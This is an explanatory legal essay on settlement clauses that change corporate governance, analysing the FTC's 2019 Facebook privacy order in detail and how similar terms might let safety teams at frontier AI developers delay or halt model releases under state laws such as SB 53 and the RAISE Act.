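# Settlement terms that change corporate governance at technology firms

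## What a governance term is and how the Facebook order came about

A governance term is a clause in a legal settlement that sets who inside a company decides a matter, reports on it or is accountable for it. Settlements between regulators and companies usually consist of payments and promises, but some also change how the company is organized. The company may agree, for instance, to set up a board committee or to appoint a compliance officer whom the chief executive cannot remove alone. The main example from the technology industry is Facebook's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law. The FTC announced the settlement in July 2019. It took effect in April 2020 and still binds the company, now called Meta Platforms.

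### How a case ends in a settlement

An FTC case starts with an investigation, which the agency normally keeps private. If the FTC then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may fight the charges before an administrative law judge, in a hearing much like a trial, or it may sign a consent agreement. By signing, it accepts a binding order and gives up its right to court review of that order, without having to admit wrongdoing. The agency normally allows thirty days for public comment before deciding whether to make the order final, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers. Lawyers call the result a consent order.

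The FTC must go to a federal district court to fine a company for breaking such an order, and the court can impose a civil penalty for each violation. The agency can therefore handle a first settlement entirely through its own proceedings, but a later settlement over a breach of the first needs a judge if the government wants a penalty. Facebook went through both stages, which explains much of the unusual structure of its settlement.

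### Money, conduct and governance

Settlement terms fall into three kinds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which sets out the Facebook settlement, has examples of each.

The payment term is the simplest. Facebook had to pay $5 billion to the US Treasury within seven days of the court entering the order, and had no further obligation under that term once it had paid.

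A conduct term sets out what a company must or must not do. Facebook had asked users for their phone numbers to protect their accounts, and the government alleged that it then used the numbers to target advertising. Part IV of the attached FTC order forbids that use, but only for numbers that Facebook obtained before the order took effect and that its own tagging system identifies as given for account security. Facebook may still use the same number if it got it some other way. The advantage of such a narrow term is that an investigator can check whether Facebook used a given number for advertising, but the term can only cover an abuse that someone has already thought of.

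Part VII.C of the Facebook order is an example of a governance term. It requires Facebook to name one or more employees as responsible for its privacy programme, and Facebook can remove them from that role only if a majority of a particular board committee votes for it. The clause is not specific to phone numbers or any other product, so it can affect decisions that nobody foresaw in 2019. It is also much easier to satisfy on paper than a ban on a particular use of phone numbers, because a committee can meet every quarter and change nothing without breaching the order.

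Conduct terms and governance terms are easy to confuse when drafting. Another clause in Part VII requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it launches any new or modified product, and to record whether the outcome was approval, approval with conditions or rejection. Under the definition used here, this is a conduct term, even though it seems to transfer decision-making power. Facebook must hold the review, but the clause does not specify who can reject a product, so Facebook remains free to choose who decides.

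### From the 2012 order to the 2019 settlement

In 2012 the FTC brought eight counts against Facebook. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) later recounted that the agency had accused the company of, among other things, misleading users about their privacy settings and about how much of their information it passed to outside app developers. The central complaint was that even when a user restricted a post to "Friends", if one of those friends installed an app, its developer could collect the user's data too. Facebook settled, and the resulting order, due to last twenty years, forbade it to misrepresent how far users could control their information. The order also required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and to have an outside professional, the assessor, examine that programme every two years.

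The affair that brought the FTC back to Facebook began when a researcher improperly sold information about tens of millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics firm. According to the SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, Facebook knew of this by December 2015. The SEC brought its own case because the company kept telling investors until March 2018 that such misuse was only a possibility. *Judge Warns Facebook in Approving Record $5B Fine for Alleged Privacy Violations* (Thomsen, 2020) recounts that the public learned of the harvesting from a whistleblower in 2018. The FTC's investigation followed, and *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*, by Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, gives the same sequence.

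The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) covered much more than Cambridge Analytica. It alleged that Facebook had added a warning about friends' apps to its privacy settings page around the time of the 2012 settlement, then removed it about four months after the order took effect. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving developers the data of users' friends, but according to the complaint it kept private arrangements with dozens of developers, some until June 2018. The complaint also alleged that Facebook penalized developers who broke its rules based partly on how much money they brought in, and never told the assessor. It further alleged that facial recognition was on by default for about 60 million users, although Facebook's policy implied that they had to opt in. Five of the six counts alleged breaches of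 the 2012 order, and the sixth, about the phone numbers, alleged a new deception. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The allegations, if true, are a fairly strong reason to try something other than another list of prohibitions. Facebook was already banned from misleading users and already had an assessor, yet according to the Justice Department it continued "the very same conduct" that had led to the first order. The judge who approved the new settlement thought the allegations pointed to "grossly insufficient transparency and accountability" in how executives made decisions about privacy. But weak enforcement would also explain these facts. The government didn't sue until 2019, although Facebook had allegedly begun to break the order within months, and a company that expects to go seven years without being sued may ignore a governance term as readily as a ban.

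The $5 billion penalty came from a rough calculation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) counted about 900 million views of Facebook pages that carried allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as one violation, which works out to roughly $5.56 per violation. The penalty equaled nearly a quarter of Facebook's after-tax profit for 2018, and the previous record for a civil penalty in an FTC case was $168 million. It looks less exceptional now. In 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements about data privacy (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The same year, a federal judge in California approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over claims that it had hidden social media's harms to young people (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs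 $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

In return for Facebook's payment, the settlement released the company, its officers and its directors from every claim that they had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, and from all other consumer-protection claims under the FTC Act that the agency knew of by that date. The breadth of this release was one reason the FTC split. The FTC (2019) announced the settlement on 24 July 2019 after a three-to-two vote, with Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson in favour and Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter against.

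Judge Timothy Kelly approved the Facebook order nine months later, on 23 April 2020, under a test that defers heavily to the government's choices. Such approval is likely but not certain. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement between the FTC and TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

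### A court order with an FTC order attached

The Facebook order has two layers. The outer layer is a five-page court order that requires Facebook to pay the penalty and consent to the FTC's reopening the 2012 case and replacing the old order with a new one. It also gives the Justice Department the same rights as the FTC to monitor the company, and keeps the court in charge of interpreting, modifying and enforcing the order.

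Nearly everything else is in the inner layer, the new FTC order, which the parties attached as "Attachment A". It has sixteen parts and runs for twenty years, or longer if the government sues over a breach. It contains both the conduct terms and the governance terms, and an exhibit at the back gives new wording for Facebook's corporate charter. The FTC could not adopt this inner order until the court had entered the outer one. The commissioners then adopted it by another vote of three to two, with the same two dissenting (FTC, 2020).

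This design left it unclear who may change the terms. When the FTC proposed tightening them in 2023, Facebook argued that only the court could do so. In May 2025, a federal appeals court held that the attachment is part of the court order, but it sent the rest of the dispute back to Judge Kelly (FindLaw, *United States of America, Appellee v. Facebook, Inc., Appellant*). The government told Kelly's court in April 2026 that the FTC may still modify its own order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta's lawyer has since argued that the court has exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A sentence in each document naming the body that may change the terms would probably have prevented the dispute.

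Three devices do most of the governance work in the inner order:

- The Independent Privacy Committee is a committee of independent directors that oversees the privacy programme and whose members have special protection against removal.
- Designated compliance officers are the employees responsible for running that programme, and Facebook cannot remove them from that role without the committee's agreement.
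- Certifications are signed statements to the FTC, by the chief executive and those officers, that the company is complying.

### Four meanings of authority

When the FTC announced the settlement, it described the committee as ending Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. That is a claim about authority, which can mean at least four different things, and a clause can grant one without granting the others.

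Access to information means that a person or committee can find out what they need to know without relying on the goodwill of the people they oversee. Regular briefings provide some access, but if management writes every briefing, the committee learns only what management chooses to tell it. This is one reason the Facebook order requires the committee to meet the assessor without managers present.

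A right to object lets someone state a disagreement before a decision takes effect, and requires the decision-maker to hear it and respond. The decision-maker can still go ahead, but the objection may carry weight, particularly if it leaves a written record that a regulator can later read.

The power to halt is the authority to delay or stop an activity until a stated condition is met. Unlike a right to object, which lets the work continue if nobody acts on the objection, it keeps the work stopped until the people who want to resume meet the condition or persuade someone with the authority to lift the halt.

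Protection from dismissal means that a boss cannot remove a person for using any of these powers unless someone else agrees. By itself, it gives the person no say in decisions. A protected compliance officer could still first hear about a product on the day it launches.

The Facebook order gives the committee a good deal of information and protects both the committee's members and the compliance officers, but it gives neither group express power to stop a product. An officer who thought the programme deficient could refuse to sign a certification, which would be awkward for the company. However, the certification falls due after the quarter has ended, when the product may already have reached users.

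This gap matters more for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have safety teams that assess a model's dangers and advise or decide on safeguards. A safety team might conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, while the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The question is whether a regulator could use a settlement clause to make the safety team's view prevail, at least until the company has met some agreed condition, and what the clause would have to contain. Copying the Facebook order would not be enough, because its committee has to meet only four times a year, and a company can decide on a release and carry it out between two meetings.

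## The legal basis for demanding a governance term

The FTC Act does not mention board committees or let the FTC decide who runs a company. Facebook has an Independent Privacy Committee because it agreed to have one, and that agreement provides much of the legal basis for requiring it.

LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, fought the FTC's charges instead of settling, and the agency ordered it to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order as unenforceable because it did not tell LabMD which specific acts to perform or stop. Facebook, by contrast, had consented to a privacy programme described in very similar words in its 2012 settlement.

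### Why consent widens what a court can approve

The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), which lawyers usually call *Local No. 93*. In 1980 an organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters sued Cleveland for discrimination in promotions. The city had been losing such cases for eight years, so it negotiated and agreed to promote 66 lieutenants at once, half of them from minorities, and to meet percentage goals later. Local No. 93, the firefighters' union, objected that the civil rights statute did not let a court order promotions for people who had not themselves suffered discrimination. The union argued that a court could not approve in a settlement what it could not order after a trial.

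Six of the nine justices disagreed. The statute limited what courts could impose, they reasoned, and in a settlement it is the parties' agreement that creates the obligations. A court may therefore approve broader terms than it could have awarded after a trial, if the settlement meets three conditions:

- It resolves a dispute over which the court has jurisdiction.
- It falls within the general scope of the case made in the complaint.
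- It furthers the objectives of the law on which the complaint rests.

The parties still cannot agree to break the law, and they cannot impose duties on anyone who has not consented. The union had a right to argue against the Cleveland settlement but not to veto it, because the settlement required nothing of the union.

If one side asks a court to change a settlement and the other side objects, consent no longer covers the change. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this explanation for its earlier decision in a case from Memphis, where a judge had added protection against layoffs to a hiring settlement over the city's objection. The judge could not do so because the statute would not have allowed that order after a trial. A governance term that rests on consent alone should therefore be complete when the company signs. If a regulator leaves a committee's powers vague, a court may be unable to define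 them later.

### The test applied to one clause

Facebook can remove a designated compliance officer only if a majority of the Independent Privacy Committee votes for it. The clause that sets this limit easily meets the legal requirements. The government sued in federal court under the FTC Act, and Facebook accepted the court's jurisdiction. One count alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, and running that programme is the officer's job. The clause also serves the Act's ban on deception, because a company's statements about privacy are somewhat more likely to be true if executives cannot sack the person who reports bad news. It does not require Facebook to do anything unlawful, and it binds only Facebook.

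The answer depends heavily on the complaint, though. If a state sues a frontier AI developer for overcharging subscribers, a settlement term that gives the company's safety team the power to halt training would probably fail the second condition, because a billing case has nothing to do with training. The same term would fit well if the complaint alleged that the developer had promised to test every model before release and then skipped the tests. An enforcer who wants a governance term should therefore allege the failure of decision-making as well as the harm that followed from it.

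### How Judge Kelly reviewed the Facebook settlement

Judge Kelly asked whether the parties had validly consented and whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and in the public interest. This standard is lenient. Under one precedent he quoted, courts should accept any decree that does not make "a mockery of judicial power". He also could not assume that the allegations were true, since a remedy that looks weak may reflect a weak case.

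Several outside groups urged him to refuse. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that $5 billion was too little and that the terms would not change how Facebook did business. It suggested the government should have made Facebook adopt a general code of fair information practices, or unwind its purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram. Other groups wanted more protection for children. The objectors also attacked the release from liability, which they feared would wipe out complaints they had already filed with the FTC.

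According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, choosing remedies was the executive branch's job. The objectors lost no rights, because private parties cannot enforce either the relevant part of the FTC Act or an FTC order. The FTC could also still pursue old violations of the Act that it had not known about, and the government told Judge Kelly that it knew of none beyond those in the complaint. His answer on the release of claims is the least satisfying part of the opinion. He acknowledged in a footnote that the release also covered undiscovered breaches of the 2012 order, whose value nobody can estimate.

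Kelly counted it in the settlement's favour that both sides had good lawyers and had bargained at length. The government seemed to accept that it would not have won a larger penalty at trial, and Facebook claimed that the FTC would have won far less. He treated the new compliance terms as no less important than the money, and singled out the committee, the protected officers, the assessor and the chief executive's certifications. He also valued the order's defined terms and fixed deadlines, because a judge who may have to enforce a settlement is entitled to insist on precision. A judge would be likely to object to a vaguer clause, such as one giving a safety team "appropriate influence" over releases.

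Kelly did not have to decide whether he could have ordered a privacy committee after a trial. He said he might well have chosen different remedies. The opinion is good authority that a judge will approve a governance term when both sides ask for it, but it is no authority that a judge will impose one.

### What the FTC can threaten

A company will consent to a governance term only if the alternative looks worse, so the enforcer's other powers matter a great deal. The FTC gets most of these powers from three sections of the FTC Act.

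Section 5(b) authorizes the FTC's administrative cases and orders, and lets the agency reopen an old order if it believes changed conditions or the public interest require it. Section 13(b) allows it to ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot use section 13(b) to recover money for consumers. The FTC therefore usually cannot threaten a fine for a first deception.

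Once a company is under an FTC order, Section 5(l) allows a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, as adjusted for inflation in 2025, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. The court can also grant injunctions and other relief to enforce the order. This is why Facebook paid the government nothing in 2012 and $5 billion in 2019. A frontier AI developer with no FTC order against it is in the same position as Facebook before 2012, so the agency would have relatively little to trade for a governance term.

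### General laws in California and New York

State attorneys general can often threaten more on a first offence. In California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, the unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can issue any order needed to prevent the practice, including appointing a receiver. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants under this law and a companion law on false advertising.

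California officials can also sue to end a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms the health or safety of a whole community. Nuisance law sets no penalty per violation, but the cost of repairing the harm can be very large. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million towards removing lead paint from homes, after a trial court ordered them to pay $1.15 billion. It is unclear whether a court would treat an AI model, or careless testing of one, as a public nuisance.

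New York's Executive Law 63(12) is probably the most useful of these laws for governance. It allows the attorney general to sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business and to seek an injunction, restitution and damages. In February 2024, after a trial under this law, Justice Arthur Engoron ordered the Trump Organization, which he found had inflated the value of its assets, to keep an outside monitor and install an independent director of compliance. An appeals court threw out the monetary penalty as an excessive fine in August 2025 but left those terms in place, and both sides appealed.

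A court has imposed something close to a designated compliance officer on an unwilling company. This makes it harder for a company to refuse when a New York attorney general asks for such an officer in a settlement, because a judge might order one anyway.

New York has since expanded the attorney general's powers. Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025) explains that the law lets the attorney general act against unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, while private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. The change took effect on 17 February 2026, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect*.

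### The two frontier AI statutes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

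The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, applies to a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The section does not provide for an injunction, but the attorney general could probably seek one by treating the breach as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. A developer would reply that the legislature had chosen a capped penalty as the remedy.

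SB 53 may be more useful as a basis for a complaint than for its penalties. A framework has to describe the developer's internal governance practices, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. If a developer promised in its framework to give a safety committee a say over releases and the chief executive ignored the committee, the attorney general could sue over that failure, and a governance term in the settlement would fall within the scope of the complaint. But developers write their own frameworks, and if they promise little about who makes decisions, the attorney general has little to enforce.

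New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise that adopted much of the California wording. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), a machine-written news report.

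Under the amendments, the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives these details, along with a penalty of $1,000 a day for developers that fail to file their disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the other penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue over missed reports or false statements, but private parties cannot sue under the act. It is less clear whether the amended act itself provides for an injunction, though this may not matter much in practice, because repeated breaches would also be repeated illegality under Executive Law 63(12).

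### How much leverage the penalties give

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue publishes one false statement about how it tested a model, and 10 million Californians read it. If the statement counts as one violation of SB 53, the penalty is at most $1 million, or about ten and a half minutes of the company's revenue. Even for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

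Under the unfair competition law, the state could argue that each reader was a separate violation, much as the FTC counted page views in the Facebook case. The total penalty would depend almost entirely on the rate per violation. The U.S. Department of Justice's motion to approve the Facebook settlement cited two contested cases for comparison, against Dish Network and Reader's Digest. The table applies the rates from those cases and others to the 10 million readers.

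| Rate per violation | Source of the rate | Total | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Maximum under the unfair competition law | $25 billion | 50% |
| $1,250 | Johnson & Johnson | $12.5 billion | 25% |
| $5.56 | Facebook settlement | $55.6 million | 0.11% |
| $2.54 | Dish Network | $25.4 million | 0.05% |
| $0.10 | Reader's Digest | $1 million | 0.002% |

The top two rows are unlikely. The trial court in the Johnson & Johnson case counted roughly 275,000 violations, not millions, and the rate per violation was much lower in the cases with very large counts. At the Reader's Digest rate, the unfair competition law would bring in no more than SB 53 would. But a company's lawyers cannot be sure which rate a court would choose, and much of the enforcer's leverage comes from that uncertainty.

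A developer may fear an injunction more than any likely fine. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, a court order that delays it by one month would cost about $417 million. States have begun to ask for such orders. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A developer facing such a request might instead accept a narrower power to halt, exercised by its own staff under agreed conditions, because it would cost less.

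### Whether federal law overrides the state statutes

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but would let the federal government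 block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled that month, according to Lau and colleagues, after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The House wording would probably preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act but not the general laws, since a ban on deceptive business practices does not target AI development. A state that expects preemption would do well to plead claims under both kinds of law. A later change in federal law can also undermine a signed settlement. *Local No. 93* discusses an older case in which a railroad and its unions had agreed to a settlement that banned compulsory union membership, as federal law then did. Congress later changed the law to permit it, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have modified the settlement to match.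 A developer could make the same argument if Congress stripped states of authority over model development, so a governance term that rests on a general consumer law is likely to last longer.

### The internal affairs doctrine

Board structure also raises a difficulty because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of a company's state of incorporation governs relations among the company, its directors, officers and shareholders. Courts adopted the rule so that a company operating in all fifty states would not face different rules in each one on matters such as how to remove a director. Facebook was a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governed its board even though its headquarters were in California and its regulator was in Washington.

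Congress can override the internal affairs doctrine, and in 2002 it required listed companies to have independent audit committees. The FTC Act has no comparable provision. If the FTC or the attorney general of California or New York unilaterally imposed new rules on a Delaware company's board, it would invite a legal challenge. Terms covering compliance officers are easier to impose, because these officers are employees and corporate law has far fewer rules about who may dismiss them.

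The Facebook order required the company to amend its charter under Delaware law, within 180 days, to make members of the privacy committee harder to remove. Delaware normally allows a majority of shareholders to remove a director, and a company that wants to require a larger vote has to put the requirement in its charter. Once Facebook had filed the amendment, the new rule operated under Delaware law rather than as a federal rule competing with it. The order forbids Facebook to alter the provision while the order lasts. It also gave Facebook more time if someone sued to block the amendment, as long as Facebook fought the suit in good faith.

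A charter amendment also needs a shareholder vote, and the shareholders had not signed the settlement. Under *Local No. 93*, a court could not bind them without their consent. This hardly mattered at Facebook, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes and signed the settlement as chief executive. A developer with scattered shareholders cannot promise how they will vote, so the drafter could make the release from liability conditional on the amendment passing. It would also be sensible to require the company to keep the provision if it reincorporates in another state.

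The second way was a sentence in Part X.D providing that nothing in the order expands or alters the fiduciary duties of Facebook's directors, meaning their legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. This avoided a direct conflict with Delaware law but somewhat limited what the committee can demand. Its members can insist that Facebook obey the order, since under Delaware law a director who knowingly lets a company break the law breaches the duty of loyalty. But the order does not entitle them to put users' privacy ahead of shareholders' interests when a product is lawful and profitable.

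In practice Delaware courts give directors wide latitude, and a member could usually defend a cautious vote as serving the company's long-term interest. The same sentence in a settlement with an AI developer would be a bigger concession, because many of the releases that worry a safety team may be legal.

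## A board committee the chief executive cannot dismiss

In April 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered an order that gave Facebook 120 days to set up the Independent Privacy Committee and a nominating committee that controls who sits on it (Part X). Facebook could create either one by rewriting the charter of an existing committee, and it now has a joint audit and privacy committee.

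### Who decides who is independent

Every member of the nominating and privacy committees must be an independent director. Facebook's executives and employees never qualify. Any other director qualifies unless the nominating committee believes that a relationship would interfere with the person's judgement. The nominating committee also decides whether a candidate for the privacy committee understands compliance programmes, can read a privacy policy and has enough relevant experience. The definition of independence does not list forbidden relationships or limit payments between a director and the company.

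Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, shows that a test of independence based on judgement can admit people with significant ties to the company or its chief executive. Hock Tan sat on the audit and privacy committee while running Broadcom, a chip company that Meta paid about $2.3 billion in 2025. Peggy Alford, who joined the committee in May 2026, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization, from 2017 to 2019. Meta's directors considered both independent. They may well have been right, and neither tie is evidence that anyone went easy on the company. There is also a decent case for relying on judgement, since a fixed list would miss an old friendship and might exclude a good candidate over a trivial contract. But a regulator who doesn't want a supplier with billions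 at stake on such a committee has to write a figure into the definition.

The order allows Alford to chair the nominating committee as well, so she leads the body that judges her own independence. The nominating committee's members must also be independent, but the committee itself decides whether they are, and Part X lets the board choose them. They lack the protection against removal that privacy committee members have. A drafter could avoid this circularity by barring anyone from sitting on both committees and by letting the regulator reject candidates, as the FTC can do for the assessor but not for directors.

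### The sole power to recommend

Facebook's board needs a favourable recommendation from the nominating committee to appoint a director, nominate one for election, or add or remove a member of the privacy committee. This gives the nominating committee only a veto, because the board can still reject anyone the committee recommends. Without that veto, a chief executive annoyed by a privacy committee member's questions could get a friendly board majority to quickly replace that member.

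An outsider will struggle to tell whether the veto limits Zuckerberg's choice of candidates. If he suggested every candidate and the nominating committee approved them all, the public record would look much the same as if the committee had run its own search. Part X does not require the committee to tell the regulator who proposed each candidate or how many it rejected, though an order could require both.

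### What the committee hears

The privacy committee must meet at least four times a year. Each quarter, managers must brief it on the state of the privacy programme, compliance with the order and material privacy risks, including any raised at an earlier meeting that persist. If the same risk appears in four consecutive briefings and the minutes record no decision, the FTC has fairly clear evidence that the committee isn't working.

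The assessor also attends every quarter. The committee meets the assessor first with managers present, then without them. After each two-yearly assessment, the private session must cover any "problems or difficulties with management". Facebook selects the assessor and supplies it with information, so the assessor has some reason to be polite in front of managers. Because the session is compulsory, nobody has to ask for it, and managers can't treat it as a sign of distrust. The private session would have failed if the FTC later uncovered a serious breach that the assessor had known about but hadn't mentioned even there.

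The main weakness is that the committee is sent too few documents. Under Part VII, the compliance officers send their quarterly report on privacy reviews to the chief executive and the assessor, but not to the committee. When an outside developer misuses the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report the incident to the assessor and the FTC, but not to the committee. The directors are guaranteed only the written privacy programme and any evaluations of it, once a year. For everything else, they depend on managers and the assessor to pick out what matters. Adding the committee to both lists of recipients would take almost no effort. Part X also gives the committee no staff, budget or lawyers of its own.

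### What the committee can decide

The committee has a binding vote only on choosing and removing the assessor and the designated compliance officers. Its other duties are to meet, review and discuss. No clause lets it stop or delay a product or attach conditions to a release, and it doesn't have to approve the privacy programme.

Suppose Facebook releases a risky feature on 2 January. The company must first carry out a privacy review, in which the committee plays no part. The compliance officers' report on the feature covers the quarter that ends on 31 March. The committee could discuss that quarter with the assessor in mid-May, when people would have been using the feature for more than four months. Managers might have told the committee about the risk sooner, but only if they had recognized it as material.

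A committee member who objected could take the matter to the full board, record the objection in the minutes or resign publicly. The board could then use its ordinary powers to withdraw the feature, but the order does not oblige it to respond. The best argument for this design is that directors who meet quarterly are badly placed to approve every product change, and a general veto would make them answerable for everything they let through. That seems a good reason to limit a veto to a few serious risks, but a weaker reason to have no veto.

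### Removing a member from the board

The board and the nominating committee decide whether to remove a director from the privacy committee. Accounts conflict on what it takes to remove a director from the board itself. The FTC said in its press release that only a supermajority of Facebook's board could fire a committee member. A legal summary on JD Supra described removal only for cause, by a vote of holders of two-thirds of the shares.

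Exhibit 1, the charter wording at the end of the order, settles the question. The vote belongs to shareholders, so the press release was wrong. The threshold is two-thirds of the voting power of all outstanding shares, as JD Supra reported, but there is no need to show cause. The two-thirds rule applies in just two situations:

- Shareholders want to remove a member solely for something the member did in good faith as part of the committee's work, which the charter calls a "Privacy Reason".
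- They give some other reason, but intend to get around the first rule.

An ordinary majority is enough for any other reason, and Zuckerberg holds that majority. The mention of cause comes from a neighbouring paragraph that takes effect only if Meta's directors move to staggered three-year terms. That change happens automatically if the Class B shares fall below half of the total vote. Those shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them.

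Because the rule depends on motive, a court might have to work out why a director lost the seat. If a member had asked difficult questions but also missed several meetings, the word "solely" could defeat a claim under the first rule, and someone would then have to prove an intent to evade that rule. The narrow wording lets shareholders remove an incompetent director in the normal way, but a clause that covered every removal of a committee member, with an exception for serious misconduct, would be far easier to enforce.

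### How many votes Zuckerberg would need

On 1 April 2026, Meta had about 2.196 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of 5.620 billion votes. Zuckerberg controlled 3.419 billion of them, or 60.8%. A two-thirds majority required 3.747 billion, so he was 328 million votes short and would have needed just under 15% of the 2.201 billion votes that other shareholders held.

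More generally, if he holds a share *p* of the vote, he needs (2/3 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of all other votes.

| Zuckerberg's share of the vote | Percentage points short of two-thirds | Share of all other votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15.7 | 32% |
| 58% | 8.7 | 21% |
| 60.8% (April 2026) | 5.8 | 15% |
| 64% | 2.7 | 7% |

The threshold is based on outstanding shares, not votes cast, so a shareholder who does not vote in effect votes against removal. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, turnout was 92.19% of the voting power. At that turnout, Zuckerberg would have needed almost 19% of the other votes present. The two largest outside shareholders, BlackRock and FMR, together held about 5.2% of all votes, so their combined support would not quite have been enough.

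One vote at the same meeting gives a rough idea of whether that many outsiders would side with Zuckerberg. A shareholder proposal on the dual-class share structure, which gives him his control, won 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The other 73.5% sided with the board. If every share present had voted, that would have been 67.8% of all outstanding votes, barely over two-thirds. The actual figure was probably lower, because some shares usually go unvoted on such proposals. Shareholders might feel differently about a particular director, but a removal vote could plausibly go either way.

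The rule therefore restrains Zuckerberg, who cannot remove a member for a Privacy Reason with his own votes alone. But the restraint weakens as his share of the votes rises, and it would disappear at two-thirds. A clause requiring a majority of the votes the chief executive does not control would be equally strong at any level of ownership.

### Waiting for the annual meeting

Zuckerberg probably doesn't need to remove anyone, because Meta's directors are all elected each year for terms that end at the next annual meeting. Exhibit 1 restricts removal, which normally means ending a term early. Neither the two-thirds rule nor the rule against evasion would seem to apply when a director's term runs out.

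The easiest way to remove the director is for the nominating committee not to renominate them, which it can do without any particular reason. If the committee does renominate the director, Zuckerberg can nominate a rival, because the committee's veto binds the board, while Meta's bylaws let shareholders nominate their own candidates. With 60.8% of the vote, he would decide that election by himself.

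The winner would not automatically get a seat on the privacy committee, since the nominating committee controls those seats. But the nominating committee's members also face election each year, so Zuckerberg could replace them at the same meeting, and the new board would then choose a new nominating committee. The protection therefore lasts about a year at most against a determined controlling shareholder.

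If Zuckerberg did this, the press would notice, and the FTC might sue on the theory that the company was evading its order. But he signed the settlement as chief executive, and the order defines that role as "acting solely in his official capacity", so it is doubtful that the order restricts how he votes his own shares. The FTC would be arguing that the clause's purpose should override its wording.

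A forced departure might also be hard to recognize. Barchart reported that two of the audit and privacy committee's three members, Hock Tan and Tracey Travis, retired from the board at the annual meeting in May 2026. There is no sign that anyone forced them out, but the public record could have looked the same if someone had.

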